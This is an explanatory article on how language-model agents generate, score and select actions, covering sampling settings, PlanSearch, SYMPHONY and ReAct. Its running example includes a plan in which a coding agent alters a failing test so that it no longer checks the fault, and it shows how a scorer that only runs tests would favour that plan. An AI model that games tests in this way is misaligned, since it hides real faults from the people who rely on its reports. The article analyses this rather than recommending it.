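# How language-model agents generate candidate actions and choose among them

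## From predicting text to choosing actions

A language-model agent is a language model together with a program that treats some of the model's text as instructions and carries them out. People use such agents to write and repair software, answer customers, operate websites and steer robots. The model only produces text. The program, usually called the scaffold and sometimes the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the commands, records what happened and picks one suggestion when the model has produced several.

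The plan an agent carries out depends on both its model and its scaffold. The model learns probabilities from text, which make some plans likely and others very unlikely. The scaffold's code determines how many plans the model generates, what rates them and which one runs.

### How a model assigns probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, put the vocabulary's size in the tens of thousands. An algorithm builds the vocabulary by merging pairs of neighbouring characters that often occur together, then pairs of the merged units, until most common words are single tokens.

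Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I went to the", where "market" and "beach" are both reasonable continuations, so both should get substantial probability. To generate text, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

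The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. If $x$ is the prompt and $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the tokens of the reply, then

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_m \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{m} P(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a model gives "run" a probability of 0.5 as the first word of its reply, "the" 0.8 after that, and "tests" 0.9 after that. The reply "run the tests" then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Long texts have very low probabilities even when each token is likely. A reply of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

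A plan such as "repair the function" can be written as a huge number of different texts, with different variable names, different comments or the same edits in another order. The probability of the plan is the sum of the probabilities of all these texts, and for an agent it usually matters more than the probability of any one of them. The proposal distribution gives the probability that the model will generate each possible candidate, given its prompt and sampling settings. A candidate can be a single action, a partial plan or a whole run. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a language model as a function that takes a prompt and returns a probability distribution over output texts.

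Training sets these probabilities by adjusting the model's internal numbers so that its distribution is as close as possible to that of a very large collection of text, most of it from the internet. Training uses the KL divergence to measure how far one distribution is from the other. Baptista and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

A model trained only to predict text is called a base model, and agents today seldom run on one. Developers follow this training with post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues note that most agents use a model already tuned to follow instructions. Post-training changes which actions an agent is likely to propose. For example, a base model given a bug report may well continue with a second bug report, since web pages that list one bug often list more,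 while a post-trained model puts most of its probability on something like a reply or a fix.

### How text becomes an action

One example is Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by one of its engineers (Bolin, 2026), describes how its scaffold works. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, notes on permissions and the working directory, and the user's request. One of the tools is a shell, the program that accepts typed commands. Under its entry in the list, a call must include a command and may also include a directory and a time limit.

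The model then generates tokens. If they form a tool call, such as one that names the shell and gives a command to print README.md, the scaffold runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This loop can run for hundreds of calls. It ends when the model outputs a message for the user instead of a tool call. Bolin points out that this message may be either an answer or a question.

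The model retains no state between calls. A failed command affects later proposals only because the scaffold has added the error message to the prompt, which changes the probabilities of the model's possible outputs. An agent's proposal distribution ten steps into a task can therefore be quite different from the one it started with, even though the model and the task are the same. A trajectory is the complete sequence of thoughts, actions and observations from the start of a task to its end.

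The same process works outside a command line, and Sumers and colleagues describe robots, websites and conversations in the same terms. The scaffold turns what the camera or web page shows into text, and it parses the model's text into a motor command, a click or a call to an online service. In each case the model's input and output are text, as in a text adventure game.

The scaffold determines what counts as an action, and scaffolds differ a good deal. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and finds that they give the model between 0 and 37 tools or action types. The agent with none is Aider, in which the user chooses the files and the scaffold extracts edits from the model's reply. If the model writes that the repository should be searched, Aider does not run a search, whereas most of the other agents would run one if the request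 were in the right format.

### Propose, score, select, execute

Sumers and colleagues break an agent's decision cycle into stages, a scheme they take over from older AI systems built on hand-written rules. With "score" in place of their "evaluate", there are four:

- Propose: the model generates one or more candidates.
- Score: a scorer assigns each candidate a value. The scorer may be a test suite, a trained reward model or a language model prompted to act as a judge.
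- Select: a selection rule turns scores or counts into a choice. It may take the highest score, draw at random with better candidates favoured, or take the most frequent answer. It may also reject everything and go back to proposing.
- Execute: the scaffold runs the choice, and the resulting observation goes into the next prompt.

Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, give these stages a compact notation. Slightly simplified, for a task $x$ and the states $s_0,\dots,s_i$ reached so far, the scaffold draws $B$ candidate actions from the model's proposal distribution $\pi$ and keeps the one whose resulting state gets the highest value $V$:

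$$a^{(1)},\dots,a^{(B)} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, s_0,\dots,s_i), \qquad a^{*}=\underset{a \,\in\, \{a^{(1)},\dots,a^{(B)}\}}{\arg\max}\; V\big(T(s_i,a)\big).$$

Here $T(s_i,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The maximum runs only over the $B$ actions the model generated, so no other action can be chosen, whatever value it would have received.

Some designs leave stages out. ReAct, a design from 2022, generates one thought and one action, then runs the action without scoring it or comparing it with alternatives, so sampling from the proposal distribution settles the choice. SayCan, a kitchen robot from the same year, skips generation. Its candidates are always the same 551 skills, such as finding an apple or going to the table, and the language model and a learned value function only score them. A language model's probabilities can therefore be used to generate actions or to rank actions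 that came from elsewhere.

We can distinguish possible, generated, scored and executed plans. The possible plans are those with non-zero probability. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, almost any text that fits in the space allowed is a possible plan, and calling a plan possible means very little. The generated plans are the few that the model produced on this occasion, the scored plans are those that received a value, and the executed plans are those that the scaffold ran.

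These sets usually shrink in that order, but not always. ReAct executes plans without scoring them. A scaffold that scores patches by running tests on them has to execute every patch, including those it later rejects, which is harmless in a disposable copy of the code but riskier on a live system. Rombaut found two ways to contain these trials. Moatless Tools, an agent, holds file changes in memory without writing them to disk, while DARS-Agent resets its container (an isolated copy of the working environment) and replays every action from the start to reach a given branch.

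An outside observer mostly sees the plans an agent executes. If an agent has never deleted a database, the model may give that plan a negligible probability, or it may generate the plan regularly and the scorer may give it a low score. These cases look the same from outside until someone changes the scorer, which could lead the agent to execute the plan in the second case.

### A failing test

In this invented example, which uses simple numbers to make the arithmetic easy, a coding agent must make a failing test pass. Four plans have non-zero probability.

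| Plan | Probability | Test score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repair the function | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B: rewrite the module | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C: ask the user | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| D: alter the test so that it no longer checks the fault | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 |

The score reflects only how well the plan does on the test. A repair usually works, and a rewrite works a little less often. Asking the user leaves the test failing, so C scores 0. The example assumes that C's true value is also 0, though a real user might welcome the question. D gets the full score because a test that checks nothing cannot fail. The fault is still there, so D's true value is 0, and it is the only plan whose score and true value differ.

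Suppose the model could generate any of four plans, A, B, C and D. The scaffold samples three candidates and gets A, A and B. It scores A and B, then executes A, which scores higher. D would have scored higher still, but the scaffold never scored it because the model did not happen to generate it.

At one extreme, a scaffold that draws a single candidate and runs it will execute A in 70 cases out of 100 on average, and D in one. At the other extreme, with the same model, probabilities and scores, a scaffold that keeps drawing until it has all four plans and then runs the highest-scoring one will execute D every time.

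### The main designs side by side

The designs in use differ mainly in how they implement the four stages. In Rombaut's sample, 7 of the 13 agents use a plain ReAct loop as their main control structure. Agentless uses a simple form of sampling, in which the model independently writes candidate patches (20 by default) and a majority vote picks one. DARS-Agent has the model generate alternatives for certain steps, and a language model acting as critic picks one without scoring them numerically. Moatless Tools can run Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs, which keeps extending the more promising branches and uses the results to update the values of the earlier steps that led to them. Its rewards range from −100 to +100. Tree of thoughts, developed for puzzles and writing tasks, uses a language model to both extend and rate partial solutions.

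Of the 13 agents, 11 combine several of these kinds of loop. In Moatless Tools, the same component calls the model and runs its actions whether a plain loop or a tree search drives it, so switching between them requires only a configuration change. The sample is small and includes only agents with public source code, which excludes Claude Code and Cursor. The counts are of designs and don't measure how many people use them.

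| Design | Candidates drawn | Level | Scorer | When anything is executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | One at a time | Step | None | After every draw |
| Best-of-n sampling | n, independently | Whole answer, patch or run | Test suite, reward model or language model as judge; a majority vote needs none | After selection, unless scoring itself means running the candidates |
| Branching with a critic (DARS-Agent) | Several at each branch point | Step | Language model as critic | During the search, in a container that the scaffold resets |
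| Tree of thoughts | Several for each partial plan kept | Partial plan | Language model as judge | Once, when the final answer goes in |
| Monte Carlo tree search, in simulation | Several per branch, over many rounds | Step, valued by where it leads | Language model's estimate | After the search |
| Monte Carlo tree search, in the environment | Several per branch, over many rounds | Step, valued by where it leads | Reward from the environment or a model's estimate | Throughout the search |

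## What the model proposes: prompts, sampling settings and repeated ideas

Two agents that run on the same model can propose very different plans, because the scaffold controls both the prompt and the settings used to sample text from the model's probabilities.

### The prompt and the history

Instructions, worked examples and the record of earlier actions all change how likely the model is to propose each action. In the failing-test example, an instruction not to change test files would probably reduce the probability of plan D (altering the test) to below 1%, while a history of three failed repairs might increase it. It's hard to predict the size of these changes without running the agent.

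Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, tested how much a short hint helps a model solve programming contest problems. They had a model summarise correct programs in plain English, then gave GPT-4o-mini each problem with its summary. A summary of only ten tokens raised its success rate significantly, and longer ones raised it further. In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote five solution sketches for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. Success rates for individual sketches clustered towards 0% and 100%. The sketch in the prompt therefore largely determines whether the programs will work, and drawing more programs from a bad sketch mostly repeats the same mistake.

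Hints can also come from an agent's own earlier runs. In *SYMPHONY*, Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026) built a planning agent of the same name from several language models. After each failed run, one of the models writes a short reflection, and the scaffold adds it to every model's later prompts. Without these shared reflections, the agent's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, fell from 0.59 to 0.45.

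### Temperature and nucleus sampling

Sampling settings change the distribution after the model has computed it. Temperature, written $T$, raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of $T=1$ leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures give likely tokens a larger share of the probability, and as $T$ approaches 0 the software always picks the most likely token. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal.

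Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. The software sorts the tokens from most to least likely, keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and gives every other token a probability of zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose each of the four plans in the running example were a single token. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the software squares the probabilities to get 0.49, 0.0625, 0.0016 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.5542. D's share is 0.0001 / 0.5542, or about 0.02%. At temperature 2 the software takes square roots, and D's share rises to about 6%. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 excludes C and D because the probabilities of A and B add up to 0.95.

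| Setting | A: repair | B: rewrite | C: ask | D: alter the test | Chance that two draws are different plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 25% | 4% | 1% | 45% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 88% | 11% | 0.3% | 0.02% | 21% |
| Temperature 2 | 51% | 31% | 12% | 6% | 63% |
| Nucleus 0.95, temperature 1 | 74% | 26% | 0 | 0 | 39% |

The best temperature depends on how the scaffold uses the candidates. If it draws one plan and runs it, the average true value is 0.89 at temperature 0.5, 0.83 at temperature 1 and 0.70 at temperature 2. A low temperature works best here because the most likely plan is also the best one. A scaffold that compares many candidates benefits little from a low temperature, since most of the candidates will be the same plan.

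Scaffolds often use temperature and nucleus sampling together. Wang and colleagues ran most of their models at temperature 0.9 with nucleus sampling at 0.95. The combination can have odd effects. If the software in the example applied temperature 2 before nucleus sampling at 0.95, A, B and C would add up to just under 94%, so D would remain a candidate.

### Why the settings act less neatly on whole plans

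A real plan is usually hundreds of tokens long, and the software applies these settings to each token separately. Suppose the model reaches D through five choices in a row, each with a probability of 40% against 60% for the alternative. D's probability is 0.4 to the fifth power, again about 1%. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 now removes nothing, because both options are needed to reach 95% at every step. Temperature 0.5 lowers D to about 0.3%, compared with 0.02% in the previous example, and temperature 2 raises it to only 1.8%. A very unlikely plan can contain no unlikely tokens, in which case cutting off unlikely tokens does not prevent it.

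High temperatures also damage the text. Suppose a tool call has 100 tokens, and at each position the correct token has a probability of 0.99 and one wrong token has 0.01. The whole call would be correct 37% of the time at temperature 1, but only about once in 14,000 attempts at temperature 2. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 would remove the wrong token at every position, which is a good reason to use it, but it would also remove a 1% token that began a different plan.

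### Separate samples or one list

A scaffold can get several candidates by querying the model several times with the same prompt, or by asking once for a list of different options. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues) calls the first method parallel sampling and the second enumeration. It adds a third, iterative sampling, in which the model proposes one candidate at a time with the earlier ones in its prompt. Parallel samples are independent of each other, but each item in a list depends on the items before it, so the model can avoid repeating itself.

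Asking the model for different plans makes rare ones much more likely to appear. In the running example, three independent draws include D about 3% of the time. If the model instead lists three different plans, picking each from those remaining in proportion to their original probabilities, D appears in about 21% of lists, and a list of four always contains it. The rare plans may be good or bad, so the final choice depends more on the scorer's accuracy.

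How well lists work seems to depend on the task. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate pairs of model outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes from separate requests scored 1.83, and jokes from a list scored 2.93. The gain was much smaller for poems (1.90 to 2.07) and almost zero for stories (2.74 to 2.76).

Zhang and colleagues' own method also asks the model to give a probability for each item in the list. It scored 3.01 for jokes, 2.39 for poems and 3.06 for stories. They argue that a model asked for one joke will most likely give a stock joke, while a model asked for a distribution will most likely give a spread of jokes close to what it learned from its training text. When they asked models directly to name a US state, the models kept giving a few answers, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out probabilities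 for the 50 states, they were close to how often each state appears in a large training corpus (KL divergence 0.12).

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that simply asking a model for all the answers works about as well as also asking for their probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, the plain request led GPT-4o to cover 48% of them in its first 10 items, 90% in 50 and 94% in 1,000. Asking for probabilities as well gave 84% at 50 items. For Llama 8B, a smaller model, the plain request gave 89% and the request with probabilities gave 90%. On questions of this kind, most of the benefit may come from asking for a list, though they are much easier than choosing an agent's next step.

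A scaffold can draw separate samples at the same time, and if 14 out of 20 agree, that agreement is information that a list of different items doesn't provide. Quality also drops as lists get longer. Zhang and colleagues noticed this and asked for only five jokes per call. Five possible next commands fit in a short reply, but five complete patches would make a long one, and an error in the first could easily carry over into the rest.

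### Why many samples may contain few ideas

Twenty independent draws from the running example contain 2.7 different plans on average. A real model could easily word all twenty differently, so counting unique texts would miss the repetition. Wang and colleagues found that repeated prompts, even at high temperatures, often changed minor aspects of a program without fixing the flaw in its idea.

They measure diversity as the share of program pairs that GPT-4o-mini judges to be based on different ideas. This measure corresponds to the last column of the table above. Across the methods and models they tested, higher diversity was correlated with larger gains from drawing many samples.

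Post-training is one reason for the repetition. The slides for *SimpleStrat*, another method for diversifying output, describe a model that plays rock in 99 out of 100 games of rock paper scissors. If rock has a probability of 0.99 and the other two moves share the rest equally, sampling at temperature 2 still produces rock 88% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of this to typicality bias, the tendency of people to prefer text that feels familiar. Developers often train models on human ratings, so the bias can pass into the model. For a single prompt, and without a noise term, Zhang and colleagues' formula for the reward $R$ that training extracts from ratings is

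$$R(y)=u(y)+\alpha\log P_0(y).$$

Here $u(y)$ is how good reply $y$ really is, $P_0(y)$ is the probability that the model gave it before this training, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $P_0$, a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. The best possible solution is known to be proportional to $P_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. Inserting the biased reward gives

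$$P^*(y)\;\propto\;P_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}.$$

Among equally good replies, training therefore raises the old probabilities to a power greater than 1, just as a temperature below 1 does. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2. Four equally good replies with probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1% would end up at 88%, 11%, 0.3% and 0.02%. But this sharpening acts on whole replies, while temperature acts on one token at a time, so a user can't exactly undo it by raising the temperature.

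To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had marked as equally correct. In each pair, the raters tended to find the reply with the higher likelihood under a base model more helpful, and the estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. These estimates use likelihood per token, while the formula uses the likelihood of the whole reply. They are good evidence for the direction of the effect but don't measure how strong the sharpening is.

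The same paper tracks the diversity of poem continuations from one model family, Tulu 3, through its training stages. It measures diversity as 1 minus the average similarity of the outputs' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. When prompted with direct requests, the model scored 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers and 10.8% after training on human preferences, so each stage roughly halved the score. Typicality bias in preference data can explain only the second drop, because the first happened before any preference training. Some of the base model's score may also come from incoherent text, which this measure would count as diverse.

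Wang and colleagues found similar evidence on coding problems when they compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models. The base models did worse with a single attempt but often caught up with or overtook the post-trained versions when each had many attempts. This held for every model they compared on two sets of fairly simple problems, but for only one model family on harder contest problems.

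Narrowing is neither inevitable nor always harmful. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more diverse than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning on examples can increase or decrease diversity. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* notes that concentrating on a few answers can help, such as when models favour efficient code. In its experiments, changing the sampling settings or the prompt wasn't enough to restore variety in book reviews and code.

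In a larger study, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people really ask. They found that each model tends to repeat itself and that different models give strikingly similar answers. According to *The Hivemind of Language Models*, a blog post about the study, 79% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8 at temperature 1. The share was still 61% at temperature 2 with a different rule for cutting unlikely tokens.

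These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that two answers to the same prompt share a language, a topic and an approximate length, which raises their similarity even if their ideas differ. For example, a metaphor that describes time as a river and one that describes it as a thief can have similar embeddings. The paper proposes the similarity between answers with different ideas as the baseline, and calculates one by clustering the answers of 43 models to 50 of the prompts. A similarity of 0.8 would be strong evidence of repetition only if answers with different ideas usually score well below that. For an agent, it is more relevant to ask whether two candidates follow the same idea, as Wang and colleagues do, although this relies on the judging model's opinion.

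### PlanSearch: varying the idea before writing the code

PlanSearch, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, builds variety into the prompts. For each programming problem it works as follows:

1. The model writes about three to six observations, such as "use binary search".
2. The scaffold forms every combination of at most two observations, including the empty one. Four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 combinations.
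3. For each combination, the model derives further observations, and the scaffold combines those in the same way.
4. From each resulting combination the model writes a solution in words. The scaffold then tells it that the idea is wrong and asks for another, which doubles the number of solutions.
5. The model turns each solution into pseudocode and then into a Python program.

Four observations at each stage give 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 programs, though in practice the number was usually 300 to 400. Many of the observations are wrong. The method doesn't check them because their purpose is to push the model towards programs it would rarely write without them.

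Wang and colleagues tested the method on LiveCodeBench, using contest problems from May to September 2024. They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ programs passes all the tests. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. The benchmark score is the average over problems.

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench | Score |
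|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 40.3% |
| 200 repeated samples (pass@200) | 55.6% |
| 200 programs from PlanSearch (pass@200) | 77.0% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows. A score of 77.0% at pass@200 means that for 77.0% of the problems, at least one of the 200 programs was correct. An agent that can submit only one program would still have to find a correct one. The paper describes the result as nearly double the best score without search, but that 41.4% comes from single attempts by another model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2. PlanSearch often made single attempts slightly worse, because spreading the proposals over more ideas lowers the probability of each one, including the most likely correct one.

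Variety also takes more tokens: PlanSearch used about 1,428 per program, against 244 for repeated sampling, so 200 ordinary samples use about as many tokens as 34 PlanSearch programs. In the paper's comparison at equal token use, PlanSearch scores higher from about 10,000 tokens per problem. The gain nearly vanished with o1-mini, a model that already reasons at length before it answers. The model scored 90.8% with 200 repeated samples and 91.3% with PlanSearch, though at that level there was little room left to improve.

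### SYMPHONY: several models as proposers

Different models have different proposal distributions, so a scaffold can also get more varied candidates by mixing models. SYMPHONY does this within a tree search. Its smaller version uses three open models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, and generates four candidates each time it extends a branch.

Zhu and colleagues counted how often all four candidates were different. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, this happened in under 20% of cases with a single model and in over 80% with all three. Task success also rose. However, the agents sampled at temperature 0.2, which makes repetition by a single model much more likely. Zhu and colleagues also tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and found little effect on task performance, with the best results at the low end, but this does not show how temperature affects the number of distinct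 candidates. Different models also tend to phrase the same step differently, so some of the extra variety may be in the wording.

Adding a scaffold instruction not to replicate previous responses worked less well and lowered task performance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that forcing responses to differ can conflict with doing the task coherently. An agent that has found the right next step needs to propose it even if another branch already contains something similar.

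To decide which model proposes next, the scaffold gives each model $i$ a priority:

$$\bar Q_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_i+1}}.$$

Here $\bar Q_i$ is the average score of the model's past proposals, $N_i$ is the number of turns it has had, and $N$ is the total number of turns. The setting $\alpha$ favors models that have had few turns and is unrelated to typicality bias. With a small $\alpha$, a model that did well early took most of the turns, and the agent behaved almost as if it had only one model. Zhu and colleagues settled on 20. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, a value this large keeps all three models in regular use even when one has done clearly better.

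Adding weaker models can help a stronger one, at least a little. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, SYMPHONY completed 60% of the tasks with GPT-4 alone and 62% with two much smaller models added. Its average score, which gives credit for partly meeting a shopper's requirements, rose from 0.80 to 0.83. But if models from different companies resemble each other as closely as Jiang and colleagues found on open-ended questions, the added models will often propose the same plan.

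## The ReAct loop: one sampled action at a time

A ReAct scaffold runs the first action the model generates, without using extra tokens to get different candidates as PlanSearch and SYMPHONY do. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the design as a way of prompting a model to mix reasoning with actions. It has since become the standard loop of coding agents and a common baseline for tree search.

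### Thoughts and actions

Let $A$ be the set of actions that an environment accepts, such as "go to cabinet 1" in a text game. ReAct enlarges this set to

$$\hat A = A \cup L,$$

where $L$ is the set of all texts. Yao and colleagues call an item from $L$ a thought. At step $t$ the model receives the context $c_t$, which contains the task and all earlier thoughts, actions and observations, and generates one item $\hat a_t$. The context then grows:

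$$c_{t+1}=\begin{cases}(c_t,\hat a_t) & \text{if } \hat a_t \text{ is a thought,}\\ (c_t,\hat a_t,o_{t+1}) & \text{if } \hat a_t \text{ is an action.}\end{cases}$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the observation that the action returns. As in Codex CLI, the scaffold runs each action, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. A thought has no effect outside the prompt, so the scaffold only appends it before the next call. The loop ends when the model generates a finishing action or the run reaches a step limit.

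In Mendes and Ritter's notation, this is the case $B=1$. The maximum runs over a single candidate, so the value function $V$ does not affect the choice.

The original agent ran on PaLM-540B, a Google model with no training for this format, so the prompt included one to six complete human-written trajectories. Thoughts and actions alternated in the question-answering tasks, but in the household and shopping tasks the model could generate a thought at any point, and most steps had none.

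In one run of the ReAct loop in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the agent needed 5 thoughts and 16 actions to put a clean knife on a countertop.

| Text from the model (shortened) | Kind | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find a knife, clean it in the sink, then put it on a countertop | Thought | |
| Knives are likely in cabinets, drawers or on countertops, so check them one by one | Thought | |
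| Go to cabinet 1 | Action | It holds a bowl |
| Go to cabinet 2 | Action | It is closed |
| Eight more places, then countertop 2 | Actions | Countertop 2 has a knife |
| Next, take the knife | Thought | |
| Take the knife | Action | The knife is in hand |
| Next, go to the sink and clean it | Thought | |
| Go to the sink, clean the knife | Actions | The knife is clean |
| Next, put it on a countertop | Thought | |
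| Go to countertop 1, put the knife there | Actions | The knife is on the countertop |

The agent found cabinet 2 closed and, without opening it, went on to cabinet 3. Opening cabinet 2 would have been reasonable, and the model likely assigned that action some probability. But the scaffold requested only one action, so nothing compared opening cabinet 2 with moving on.

### What a thought changes

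A thought affects the outcome by changing the probabilities of later actions. If $h$ is a thought that the model might write before it acts, the probability of action $a$ is an average over all such thoughts:

$$P(a\mid c)=\sum_h P(h\mid c)\,P(a\mid c,h).$$

In the failing-test example, suppose the model writes "the test itself looks wrong" 10% of the time. Plan D (altering the test) has a probability of 10% after that thought and zero after any other. D's overall probability is still 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, but whether the model can choose D now depends on which thought it writes first.

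Yao and colleagues demonstrated this effect by editing a failing ALFWorld run by hand. They deleted a false sentence from one thought and added some hints to another, but did not edit any actions. The agent then completed the task.

A thought is also the only place where a ReAct agent can weigh alternatives. One WebShop task asked for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. Without thoughts, the agent clicked the first search result, a strawberry banana snack at $85, and bought it, scoring 0.125 out of 1. With thoughts, the model wrote a sentence about why each of the first three results did or didn't fit, then opened the third, chose the right flavour and pack size, and scored 1.0. The scaffold treated the comparison as ordinary text. It didn't extract or score the three options, and it would have run whatever action came next, even one that contradicted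 the thought. Models trained to reason at length can compare many more options within one output, but the scaffold still receives a single action.

### The original results

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotpotQA and on Fever, a set of claims that the agent must mark as supported, refuted or undecidable from Wikipedia. The agent could search for a page, look up a phrase on it or finish with an answer. The search tool was deliberately weak and returned only the first five sentences of a page. The scores below are percentages for PaLM-540B, which Google has since withdrawn, so they are mainly of historical interest.

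| Prompting method | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning only, majority of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, with the majority vote as fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, with ReAct as fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct beat acting alone on both datasets, but it beat reasoning alone only on Fever. Combining ReAct with a vote over many sampled answers gave the best results. The method in the last row used ReAct only when fewer than half of the sampled answers agreed. Systems trained specifically for these datasets still scored much higher than all of these methods, at 67.5 and 89.5.

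The gains were larger in tasks that require many actions. ReAct succeeded in 71% of 134 ALFWorld games with the best of six prompts, compared with 45% for actions alone. BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, succeeded in 37%. The average over the six ReAct prompts was only 57%, so the choice of worked examples mattered considerably. On WebShop, ReAct completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 30.1% for actions alone and 59.6% for human experts.

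GPT-3 gave results similar to PaLM's, scoring higher on ALFWorld (78.4%) but lower on WebShop (35.8%) and Fever, according to the paper's code page, *ReAct Prompting*.

### Failed runs and repetition loops

To find out why runs failed, Yao and colleagues labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs from ReAct, and the same number from reasoning alone. They attributed 47% of ReAct's failures to reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating earlier steps. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. In 29%, the answer was right but didn't match the dataset's wording. None of ReAct's failures came from invented facts, compared with 56% of the failures of reasoning alone.

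The agent repeated itself when it played the knife game without thoughts. It picked up the knife and tried to clean it before going to the sink, and the game returned a message that nothing had happened. The agent then moved between the three countertops, repeatedly issuing the same useless commands in the same order.

Thoughts don't always prevent this. In another version, the prompt limited thoughts to the current goal, and the model wrote that it needed to find a clean knife. It took a dirty one, put it on the countertop, and then kept trying to put the same knife down. The model had left cleaning out of the plan in its early thought, and it repeated the mistake in later ones.

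Yao and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, is partly responsible for the repetition. Each repetition adds to a pattern in the prompt, and a model trained to predict text tends to continue patterns. Suppose the repeated command has a 90% probability at each step. At temperature 1, the agent would issue it ten times in a row in about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). With greedy decoding, it would do so every time. Random sampling gives the agent a chance to escape, but that chance shrinks if each repetition makes the command more likely.

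More recent agents have the same problem. Rombaut cites an analysis by Bouzenia and Pradel of three coding agents, in which failing runs tended to repeat actions without adapting to the results. Rombaut also cites a study by Majgaonkar and colleagues, in which failing runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones. ReAct scaffolds have no scorer to detect when a run has stopped making progress, so unless the model changes its approach, a step or cost limit has to end the run.

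### Do the thoughts explain the gains?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argue that the thoughts contributed little and that ReAct worked because the worked examples in the prompt closely resembled the task. The peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), adds more models, tests on WebShop and a baseline without thoughts.

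They changed only the examples in the prompt. Some versions moved all the thoughts to the start of each example, or replaced them with an empty phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. Others kept the thoughts but made the examples less similar to the task, for instance by calling a cabinet a cupboard or using examples from a different type of task. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games each model completed.

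| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (0613) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Empty phrase as thought | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50 |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

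The evidence against interleaving thoughts with actions is fairly good. Three of the four models did better with all the thoughts at the start, and GPT-4 did far better with none. The evidence that the content of thoughts hardly matters is weaker, because Claude's success rate fell by almost half when the thoughts were empty, and GPT-3.5 Instruct also did worse. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games per version, so a ten-point difference between two of their scores could easily be chance.

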